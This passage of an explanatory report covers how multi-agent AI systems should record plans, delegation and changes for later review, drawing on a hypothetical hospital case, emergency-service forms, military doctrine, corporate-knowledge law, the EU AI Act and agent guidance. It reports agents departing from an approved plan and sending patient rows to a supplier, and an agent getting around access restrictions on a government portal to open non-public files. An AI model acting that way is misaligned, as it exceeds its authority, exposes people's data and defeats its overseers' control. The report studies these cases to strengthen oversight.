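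TraceElephant gives a rough idea of how much harder review becomes when part of the record is missing. Removing the agents' inputs cut step accuracy from 30% to 19%, even though the investigator could still read every agent's output. With LatentMAS, most of the outputs would be unreadable as well. A developer could ask each agent to write a summary alongside the numbers, but the next agent would act on the numbers, and nobody could easily check that the summary matched them. An organisation that needs to reconstruct its agents' work should therefore require them to write assignments and changes to the plan in text, even if they use a faster channel for other things.

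### What people can check before and during the work

Most of these experiments concern failures that have already happened. There is less evidence about whether people can catch a problem by reviewing the plan.

Microsoft designed Magentic-UI, released in 2025, for this kind of review. It builds on Magentic-One and shows the user a plan before work starts. The user can add, delete or rewrite steps, interrupt the agents later, and approve risky actions one at a time. In Microsoft's test on GAIA tasks, the system completed 30.3% on its own and 51.9% with help from a simulated user who had extra information about each task. It asked for help in only about 10% of tasks.

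This suggests that a little help at the right moment can be valuable. However, the simulated user was an AI model, which doesn't get tired or approve a plan without reading it. The test also measured whether the system got the right answer, not whether the reviewer noticed a harmful step.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), a study in which 248 people used AI agents for everyday tasks with different levels of risk, is less encouraging. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary during execution. But people easily misplaced their trust when a plan merely looked plausible.

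The hospital's plan would look plausible, and an officer asked only "Do you approve this plan?" may well say yes. Specific questions beside the plan would probably help, such as which data leaves the hospital and whether anyone could identify a patient from it. The study also suggests that approval at the start isn't enough, which fits the hospital's case.

### Summaries and full logs

How much people can read limits every kind of review. The three Who&When experts spent 84 hours on 184 logs, or about 27 minutes per log, even though about two-thirds of them had ten steps or fewer. At that rate, a reviewer at a hospital that ran 20 such jobs a day would need more than nine hours to read each day's logs. Logs as long as those in LongRCA Bench would take far longer.

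A summary can hide the error, even though it is the obvious solution. In the travel-plan case, a summary might say that "the agents checked the budget and corrected a mistake". That would be true, but it would make a reader less likely to look at the price of the lodging. Similarly, "C supplied the data that D needed for its filters" accurately describes the moment when the hospital's job went wrong, but doesn't reveal the error.

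Even AI models lose track of details in full logs. DeepSeek V4 Flash found the right step in 7.6% of the LongRCA runs when it read the whole log at once, less than a third of the rate for the method that used summaries to choose what to read. The summaries may not account for all of the improvement, because the methods differ in other ways too. The summary-based method also still needed the original entries, since its final judgment was based on them, with the summaries only as background.

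The human annotators of LongRCA Bench worked in much the same way. They had AI-written summaries of the agents' activity to help them navigate the log, but had to support every conclusion with evidence from the original log. The hospital could apply the same rule by linking each sentence of a summary to the log entries it is based on. The officer could then click on "C supplied the data", see a table with one row per patient, and compare it with the totals specified in the plan.

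## How these records differ from those of human teams

Investigators of human teams usually have much less to read than the LongRCA annotators had, because nobody transcribes every remark in a fire crew or an operating theatre. Investigators can still find out a lot, largely by asking the people involved. Emergency services and armies have had decades to work out what must be written down and what people can be left to remember, and they have published the results in detail.

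### The forms of the Incident Command System

US emergency services use the Incident Command System (ICS) to organise their response to fires, floods and other disasters, and hospitals use a version of it. Each stretch of work, called an operational period, has an incident action plan. *Incident Action Plan (IAP)*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes this as a written plan covering objectives, tactics, organisation, assignments, resources and safety.

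The plan is a set of forms, and responders log their work on a separate form. The entries below are invented examples for a flood that threatens the hospital's ground floor.

| Form | What it records | Invented entry | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICS 202, objectives | Objectives and priorities for the period, with the incident commander's signature | "Move all 40 ground-floor patients upstairs by 18:00." | How to move them |
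| ICS 204, assignments | Each group's leader, members, equipment, contacts, objective and special instructions | "Group 2: move the 12 patients in Ward B. Two need oxygen throughout." | The route, the order of patients and who carries whom |
| ICS 214, activity log | Times and notable activities | "15:10: lift failed. Continued by the stairs." | What counts as notable, and why the group made its choices |

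FEMA's *ICS Forms Booklet* (2010) asks for objectives that are specific, measurable and tied to a time. An assignment states what a group should achieve, and the incident commander has to approve it. Some assignments go out by radio or telephone, so their exact wording may be lost. FEMA's *ICS-214* requires all supervisors to keep an activity log. The original logs go to a Documentation Unit, and agencies use them for reviews after the incident and reimbursement claims.

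Limits and authority have their own documents. According to *Common ICS Forms Descriptions*, a supplementary form, ICS 202A, records key decisions, priorities and constraints. *Resource Center Home Help*, an archived FEMA glossary, says the executive who puts an incident commander in charge can set objectives and constraints in a "delegation of authority", which many agencies require in writing.

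These documents record much the same information as the goal, limits and authority fields of a plan record. The forms record less about the connections between tasks. ICS 204 has no field for the other assignments a job depends on. The log in the North Carolina Department of Public Safety's *Activity Log (ICS 214)* has one column for the time and one for the activity, so no column links an entry to an objective.

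People fill these gaps. FEMA's *Lesson Overview* describes supervisors who go into the field to watch the work and crews who report how their assignments are going. An outgoing incident commander gives the replacement a briefing form and what the forms booklet calls "a more detailed oral briefing". Even activity logs are written as if somebody will be around to explain them. One entry in the California Hospital Association's *HICS 214 Activity Log Example* (2024) reads "0845 Participated in Command and General Staff Meeting". An investigator who wanted to know what was decided there would have to find other documents or ask somebody who attended.

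### Commander's intent

Armies also face an opponent who is trying to wreck the plan. *ADP 6-0*, the U.S. Army's 2019 doctrine on command, cites the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who believed that no plan was at all certain beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force.

To deal with this, commanders state their intent, which is the purpose of the operation and the situation it should bring about. If the detailed plan fails, subordinates who know the intent can keep working towards it without new orders. The orders focus on purpose and essential coordination, and leave most of the method to the people who carry them out. The British field marshal William Slim had others draft his orders but wrote the statement of intent himself, because everything else depended on it.

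The doctrine's example is a letter from April 1864 in which General Ulysses Grant told General William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army and damage the enemy's resources. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. In his reply six days later, Sherman restated the goal in his own words and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union commanders. Grant could therefore check Sherman's understanding of the goal before the campaign began. A plan record allows the same check because it contains two versions of the goal.

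*ADP 6-0* also recommends that subordinates understand the intent of the commander two levels above them. For worker agent C, that would be the operations manager, who is above the orchestrator. The manager might have written, for example, "Let the supplier compare clinics. Nobody outside the hospital should be able to learn which patients missed appointments." This would have given C a reason to refuse D's request for patient rows, although an agent might not apply it.

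Orders also gain detail as they pass down the chain. Moltke, quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate*, advised that higher commanders give shorter and more general orders, and that each lower command add the precision it needs. The hospital's orchestrator similarly expanded two sentences into seven tasks. An army officer probably remembers adding a detail and can explain it, but a plan record has to show which details came from the requester and which an agent added.

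Stating the intent is enough only among people who already have a lot in common. According to *ADP 6-0*, subordinates need competence and mutual trust, which come from training and shared experience. Common doctrine and a common professional language allow even hastily assembled units to work together. *ADP 6-0* accepts tighter control where units must synchronise closely, and tells commanders to consider the risk, the legal and ethical ambiguity, and the level of training and trust. By those criteria, agents that handle patient data need detailed limits as well as a statement of intent.

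The doctrine describes how the Army wants its units to behave, but they do not always behave that way. The U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* acknowledges this "say-do gap."

### Why people can leave so much unwritten

Professional training accounts for part of the difference. If the hospital gave the dashboard to four human analysts, at least one would probably know that patient-level data shouldn't go to a supplier, even if nobody had written that down for this job. A language model's training data probably includes many such rules, and the model could recite them if asked. It is harder to predict whether the model will apply an unstated rule during a task, so the record should state the rule.

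Members of a team also remember things for one another, which the psychologist Daniel Wegner called transactive memory in *Transactive Memory* (1987). A 1985 definition quoted in Theiner's *Transactive Memory Systems* (2013) includes both the members' own memories and the communication between them. Wegner later compared such groups to computers in a network. For this memory to work, members have to learn who knows what, assign new information to somebody, and plan how to find it again. In a human team at the hospital, C might not know what the clinic codes mean but would know that B did.

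This kind of arrangement can work without paperwork, and paperwork can even disrupt it. In a 1991 experiment, Wegner and two colleagues asked dating couples and pairs of strangers to memorise material. The couples remembered more than the strangers when nobody told them how to divide it, but less when the experimenters assigned topics to each partner. The assigned system seems to have interfered with one the couples already had. Dating couples are a poor model of an office, and a 2018 review, *Transactive memory in small, intimate groups*, notes that it is hard to measure whether a group's memory amounts to more than its members' memories. Still, the result suggests that agents have one advantage, because newly started agents have no habits of working together that a rule about which of them keeps which information could disrupt.

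Agents do need some kind of directory, though. An A2A card describes what an agent can do but not what it has read, so it wouldn't help D find out which agent had seen the condition about patients. D could find that in a plan record that listed each agent's inputs.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman gave a different reason why short plans can work. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she argued that people use a plan to get their bearings, but the plan doesn't determine what they do. Someone about to take a canoe through rapids might plan to keep left, pass between two rocks and then cut right. Once in the water, they respond to the current with whatever skill they have. The plan still helps them reach a good position from which to use that skill. Suchman was criticising AI research that treated plans almost as programs for action. The later SharedPlans model fits her view better, since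 it allows a group to start work with an unfinished plan.

Suchman's main case was a photocopier with a built-in help system. The system was built on the assumption that users were following a certain plan, and it could detect only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button or opening a cover. It couldn't detect two users' conversation about what had gone wrong. If an action happened to fit the plan, the machine displayed the next instruction even when the users had misunderstood the previous one.

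A program that compares the hospital's trace with its plan is similarly limited. It can detect that C sent patient rows instead of totals, but it can't tell a harmful departure from a sensible repair unless the record includes enough about the task's purpose and the reason for the change. Someone supervising human analysts in the same room would learn much of this by listening. Suchman's argument therefore supports recording and explaining departures from the plan, but not treating every departure as a failure.

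### The comparison point by point

| | Human team | Group of AI agents | Consequence for the plan record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Lasts after the job, but fades and changes | Usually ends with the run unless the system saves it | It has to answer questions that investigators would otherwise ask a person |
| Differences between members | Different training and experience | Often copies of one model with different instructions and inputs | It has to identify each copy and what that copy had read |
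| Speed and number | A few people who take minutes or hours to change a plan | Possibly hundreds of agents that can change it in seconds | Software has to write most entries and choose which ones people see |
| Reasoning | Mostly unspoken | Partly in text that the system can save | It can point to reasoning from the time of the decision |
| Later explanations | A witness's account, which may be mistaken or dishonest | New text, which may not report the real cause | It should rely on evidence from the time |
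| Personal liability | A member can lose a job or face a court | None for the agent | It has to name the people who set the goal and approved the work |

The first and fifth rows are connected. If investigators ask the hospital's analyst why she sent the patient rows, she may remember something she never wrote down. If they ask C's model after the run, without C's saved context, a new copy with no memory of the run reads the log and produces a likely explanation. Restoring C's context would help, but C's answer could still leave out the real cause, as chains of thought sometimes do.

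People also misremember, and some lie. Unlike human memory, a saved context doesn't fade or change in light of later events. The hospital could check whether the condition about patients was in C's context at 14:12, but it could never be as certain of what an analyst had in mind at that moment.

Copies of a model are worse than colleagues at catching each other's errors, since they tend to share blind spots. They also have little of the specialised knowledge that transactive memory depends on. But investigators can experiment with copies. Suppose the hospital starts 20 copies from the state saved just before C replied to D. If 18 of them send the patient rows, the fault is probably in the instructions or the model. If only one does, C's choice was probably unusual, and changing the instructions might help less. The hospital can't rerun a human analyst's decision like this. The experiment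 requires a complete saved state and a model that the developer hasn't withdrawn.

Human planning systems are also built for a slower pace. In the ICS, commanders and staff meet to prepare the plan for the next operational period, and supervisors watch the work in between. C and D changed the hospital's plan in two minutes. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. Reading them at ten seconds each would take a person about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. Supervisors can't monitor work at that speed by walking around, so software has to do it.

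In other ways, the records of AI agents can be much better than human ones. The system can save an assignment word for word, while an ICS assignment given by radio may survive only in someone's memory. It can record what each agent read and when, and it doesn't depend on a tired supervisor to decide which events are notable. It can also keep the agents' written reasoning, whereas a hospital couldn't reasonably record every staff conversation, let alone what the staff were thinking.

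Extra detail doesn't make up for the absence of a responsible person. When an incident commander signs ICS 202, a named person with a career and legal duties has accepted the objectives. An agent's digital signature can prove which agent wrote an entry, but the agent can't be taken to court or lose a licence. *ADP 6-0* states that commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. The same rule makes sense for a group of agents, so the delegation chain should continue past the orchestrator to a responsible person.

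### Need-to-know and collective knowledge

Organisations often divide information among people on purpose. Under a need-to-know rule, people receive information only if their work requires it. US rules on classified information require both a security clearance and a need to know, so a cleared analyst still can't read every secret file. If the analyst turns out to be a spy, the rule limits what they can give away.

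This conflicts with the thinking behind commander's intent. *ADP 6-0* calls for information to reach the lowest possible level, because people there can then make better decisions. An organisation that divides a plan too finely loses some of that judgement. Human compartments are rarely perfect, however, because employees gossip, change departments and sometimes report things that worry them. A worker agent with a narrow assignment may do none of this unless its developer gives it a way to raise concerns and instructs the agent to use it.

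Divided knowledge can also provide an excuse. US law has long treated a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, a law review article, explains that this left a gap, because managers could split up illegal work so that no employee knew all of it. US courts have occasionally closed the gap with the collective knowledge doctrine, which adds up what separate employees know.

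The leading case is from 1987. The law at the time required banks to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within 15 days. On 31 occasions, a customer of the Bank of New England gave a teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000 but together worth more, and received the total in cash. The bank filed no reports until it received a grand jury subpoena.

At the trial in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*, the judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew all three. The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it merely for poor internal communication. Judge Bownes (1987), writing for the appeals court, rejected the objection and upheld the conviction. He reasoned that corporations "compartmentalize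 knowledge" by dividing duties into small parts, and that these parts together make up what the corporation knows, whether or not employees in one part know what those in another are doing.

The prosecution had to prove more than the employees' combined knowledge. It also had to show that the bank broke the law wilfully, either because an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or because the bank as an organisation had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. There was also evidence that individual employees knew enough on their own. Two head tellers knew about both the withdrawals and the bank's filing rules, and a former teller testified that one of them had deliberately not reported a withdrawal because the man was "a good customer". The court could probably have upheld the verdict without combining employees' knowledge, although the jury acquitted both head tellers of aiding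 the offence.

Later courts have used the doctrine only sporadically, according to *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), an article from the law firm Covington. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis criticises corporate law for applying one doctrine of knowledge to all companies, even though what knowledge involves depends on a company's size and industry. For example, a small clinic where everyone shares an office is quite different from a hospital group with 10,000 employees.

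The doctrine's reasoning fits the hospital's agents well in one respect. Each of the four worker agents knew only part of what exposed the patients. The hospital set up this division of work and benefited from it, so it could not convincingly argue that nobody knew all of it. Combining what the agents knew would also be easier than in the bank's case, where the prosecution relied partly on a teller's testimony, because a good trace would show exactly what each agent had read.

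The legal comparison is much weaker. The judgment is about employees, and an AI agent isn't one. A court would have to decide whether text in an agent's context window counts as something the hospital knew. The jury instruction also combined parts of a legal requirement, while the hospital's case would mean combining facts about data. However, the appeals court's broader reasoning covers both. It is also doubtful that an agent can break the law wilfully as an employee can.

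The test of flagrant indifference is easier to apply to AI agents, because it concerns the organisation's own conduct. The trial judge told the jury to look at how the bank had informed its employees of the law, checked their compliance, responded to information and carried out its policies. A court could ask whether the hospital gave every agent the condition about patients, whether anyone checked the dashboard against that condition, and what staff did when a monitor raised an alert.

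A cautious company might still decide that keeping fewer records is safer. Internal documents badly hurt the Bank of New England in court, including a May 1983 memo that told branch managers and head tellers to report multiple transactions adding up to more than $10,000 in a day. A plan record showing that the hospital's agents had switched from totals to patient rows would be similarly awkward. But without such a record, a company would have trouble showing that it had tried to check its agents' work, and a jury might take that as indifference.

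## What laws and standards require to be kept

The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs from the AI systems it classes as high-risk, but its article on logging does not mention plans or delegation. Agencies in Singapore, Australia and elsewhere have published voluntary advice on what to record about agents, which mentions both.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. For most systems the article gives no list of fields. The logs have to cover events relevant to three purposes:

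- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification";
- helping the provider, which developed the system or had it developed, to monitor it after release;
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation.

A hospital that built its own group of agents would be both provider and deployer.

The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. Even these requirements do not include recording a goal or a task.

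The hospital's dashboard of missed appointments would probably not count as high-risk by itself. But assume that the hospital is in the EU and that its dashboard job runs on a high-risk system, such as one that also decides for a public authority which patients lose access to a clinic. Annex III of the Act lists decisions about eligibility for public healthcare as high-risk. The logging duty starts on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Amendments in 2026 postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

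On this assumption, the log would almost certainly have to show D's upload to the supplier, since exposing patients' data puts their fundamental rights at risk. C's transfer of patient rows and D's message asking for them also seem relevant to identifying that risk. The duty therefore probably covers a change of plan that appears as an event. It is much harder to find a duty to keep the goal in the manager's words, the orchestrator's restatement, or the task graph that the data protection officer approved. Without these, the log would show that C sent patient rows but not that the plan allowed only totals.

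*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary event logs are "conformance-insufficient" for high-risk work that people share with AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight, which a list of inputs, outputs and tool calls does not capture. Regulators and courts may not read the law this way, but the text gives the argument some support. Article 12 requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and a system that divides up its own work arguably needs more traceability than one that sorts X-rays.

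A "substantial modification" is a change to a released system that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. C and D's agreement probably doesn't qualify, because it changed one job and not the system. But a provider whose agents choose their own tasks has to decide in advance how much the agents may rearrange their work.

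According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, risk assessors expect a full list of a system's activities before they approve it, but nobody can write that list for a general-purpose agent. The department asks, as an open question, whether assessors could approve the agents' plans instead of the agents. This would make the plan record part of the approval process.

### Human oversight and the six-month minimum

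Article 14 of the Act, in its 2024 text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much.

An officer who saw the hospital's seven tasks only as separate permission prompts would struggle to do all this, so a provider may in practice have to show the plan. Article 14 does not require anyone to keep the plan afterwards, so a display that disappeared when the job ended could be enough.

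In the 2024 text, Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If the hospital finished its job on 10 January and kept the logs for the minimum, it could delete them on 10 July. If a patient recognised herself in the dashboard and complained in August, the logs might already have been deleted.

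The duty in these articles applies only to logs "under their control", so it does not require the hospital to keep logs that exist only on the supplier's systems.

### Guidance written for agents

Two sets of government guidance deal directly with agents. The first is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The second, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), is also a set of recommendations, written by cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

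| Document | Status | Plans and goals | Delegation | Groups of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| IMDA | Voluntary | "Log the agent's plan and reasoning for the user to evaluate and verify" | "Such delegations of authority should be clearly recorded" | Trace each step and the interactions between agents |
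| Australian Signals Directorate | Voluntary | Check for goal drift by "comparing active objectives against approved baseline specifications" | No unapproved delegation without "explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains" | "Unified audit logs for all inter-agent interactions" |
| Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Voluntary | State the objective in each handoff | Name the sender, the receiver and the delegated task | Give overseers a graph of how information flows |

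IMDA comes closest to asking for a plan record, but it refers to the plan of a single agent, so the hospital's developer could log the orchestrator's plan and omit the agreement between C and D. It doesn't specify what a plan should contain or whether developers should keep old versions. Its recommendation on delegation covers the authority a person gives an agent, and a developer would have to extend it to assignments between agents.

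The framework is more useful for judging the quality of approvals. It suggests tracking how long reviewers take to respond and how often they reject or change what agents propose. If the hospital's officer approved 60 plans in a month, rejected none and took about four seconds over each, the plan record would contain 60 valid approvals but very little evidence that the officer had reviewed the plans.

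The Australian Signals Directorate's most valuable recommendation for the hospital is probably to compare objectives, which requires a stored, approved version of the goal. The comparison would happen before the work starts, early enough to catch the change to "names removed". The guidance also recommends that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them. In July, a follow-up from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that organisations should set explicit limits on autonomous planning.

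The same agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A hospital that followed this advice would not give its agents identifiable patient data, which would remove most of its record-keeping problem. Many organisations will probably ignore the advice, because sensitive work is often what they most want to automate.

Technical standards could make these recommendations more precise. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the standards as immature and refer readers to general frameworks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. Common field names would be especially helpful when the hospital has to match its log with a supplier's.

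### Who can obtain the records

A duty to keep records is of limited use to the hospital if another organisation holds them. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources sorts groups of agents into three tiers, according to how much governance the organisations behind them share. Applied to the hospital's records, the tiers would work roughly like this:

| Tier | Hospital example | Who can demand the records | Who can join them up | Who can read them |
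|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | The hospital runs all five agents | The hospital | The hospital, if its logs share task numbers | Anyone the hospital authorises |
| Federated governance: several organisations accept common rules | The supplier's agent builds the dashboard under a contract | Each party, as far as the rules allow | A party or operator that the rules appoint | The people the rules name |
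| Open environments: no central authority | The supplier's agent passes work to an unknown agent online | Nobody by default, though a court or regulator may have powers | Nobody by default | Each owner, for its own records |

A system's tier isn't always obvious. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources counts a division or even a team as an organisation if it governs its own agents, so two hospital departments could need a federated agreement. A system can also change tier without the hospital deciding anything. If one of the supplier's employees starts using an agent to query the dashboard, the hospital's system interacts with an agent that the hospital does not control.

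The system stays in the first tier even when an AI company runs the underlying model, because the department treats the company and the hospital as joint deployers of one agent. But the company may hold some of the logs, so the hospital still needs a contract that gives it access to them.

Contracts matter even more in the second tier. IMDA recommends asking outside providers for logs of tool calls and access history, and narrowing the job or choosing another provider if a provider can't supply them. The hospital's contract might require the supplier to include the hospital's task numbers in its log entries, keep the entries for two years and hand them over within three days of a request.

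Under such a clause, the supplier has a reason to delay if its own agent caused the leak. It would be safer for both parties to send the agreed entries to a shared store during the work, so that neither could decide what to disclose after learning what had gone wrong.

In an open environment, the hospital may not know whom to ask. The department sees two options, either restricting the agent tightly or letting it deal only with agents that can prove they meet voluntary standards. The identity registers needed for that proof are not yet widely established. The National AI Centre's *When AI agents interact* advises Australian businesses to assume that an agent in contact with anonymous parties might be attacked, and to limit what it can access.

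Organisations affected by an AI agent's actions may not be told for months. Infosecurity Magazine reports that on 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. Services Australia, a government agency, was not notified until 10 September, 84 days later. If the portal had kept access logs for only 30 days, its logs of the incident would have been gone by then. Even complete access logs would show only which files the agent had opened, and OpenAI would hold the record of what the agent was trying to do.

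### Limits on keeping everything

EU data protection law prevents the hospital from storing every message, file and tool call indefinitely, because it requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose and to delete it when they no longer need it.

When agents pass files to each other, logs can end up holding many copies of the same data. If the hospital logged every input and output, a patient's age would appear in A's export, twice in the cleaning task, twice in the join and again when D received the rows. The hospital would have to find all six copies if the patient had a right to have them deleted. IMDA warns that a system is more likely to log sensitive data by accident when its agents share context and intermediate results.

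Agents may also include personal data that a task doesn't need. The framework describes a test, run by Google and Singapore government agencies, in which an agent filled in applications for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it added irrelevant personal details. The testers learned from its logged reasoning that it sometimes considered the details relevant or presumed it had to include everything it had received. The log was therefore the best evidence of a privacy failure, and presumably also contained some of those details.

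Trade secrets limit what other organisations will share. A supplier's plan and assignments could reveal its prompts, its pricing rules or how it divides up a job. The A2A protocol also leaves an agent's internal plan private by design. The hospital has a stronger case for demanding a record of what happened to its data than for demanding the supplier's whole plan.

Developers can greatly reduce the storage a log needs by saving only the text added before each model call. Suppose an agent makes 100 model calls and its context grows by 2,000 tokens before each one. Saving the full input to every call would take 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 10.1 million tokens. Saving only the new text would take 200,000, about a fiftieth as much, and software could rebuild each input from it. The method fails if the system truncates or clears a context without logging it, because the rebuilt input would include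 text the agent no longer had.

The size of the log is a bigger problem for readers. The Australian Signals Directorate says agents' logs are often repetitive, loosely structured or irrelevant to oversight, so useful information is hard to find.

### What partial records lose

The least drastic measure is to keep the full trace but restrict who can open it. This loses little evidence, but it slows down investigations. It also doesn't satisfy a legal duty to delete data, since the restricted data is still stored.

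Redaction removes the sensitive values and keeps the rest. The log could show that C sent D a table with an age column, but not the ages themselves. A reviewer could still see the change from totals to patient rows, but could no longer check, for example, whether C had cleaned the ages correctly. Redaction software can also miss personal details in ordinary sentences, such as a message from C about "the 94-year-old in the last row".

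Redaction can break the hash chain of a tamper-evident log, because deleting a value changes the hash of the entry. Developers can avoid this by hashing each field separately and building the chain from those hashes. The software can then delete a value but keep its hash, which leaves the chain intact.

The hospital could go further and store only a hash of each file. If the supplier later produced the table it received, the hospital could check whether it was exactly the table C had sent. But if nobody still had the file, the hospital could not tell from the hash whether it had contained totals or patient rows, so it would be better to also keep the column names and the number of rows, which reveal very little about any patient.

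Hashes of short values aren't anonymous. 100 possible ages and 10,000 postcodes give only a million combinations, so an ordinary computer can hash them all in seconds and look for a match. Adding a long secret value before hashing prevents this, but an auditor then needs the secret to check anything. If the hospital destroys the secret to protect the patients, it can no longer use the hashes as evidence.

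Another approach is to keep the data away from the agents. In a case study in the IMDA framework, the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 describes a payroll agent that never receives salaries or bank details. The agent works with meaningless reference numbers, while a protected area of hardware does the calculations and records every step, including blocked actions. The hospital's agents could arrange a join in the same way without reading any rows. But they could not notice an obviously wrong age, and an auditor would have to examine the program that did the join.

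The hospital could also set different retention periods, such as six months for the trace and five years for a plan record without patient data. In the third year, an investigator could still see which version the officer had approved, but could check the record's account of what C sent only if the hospital had kept the few trace entries that showed data leaving the building.
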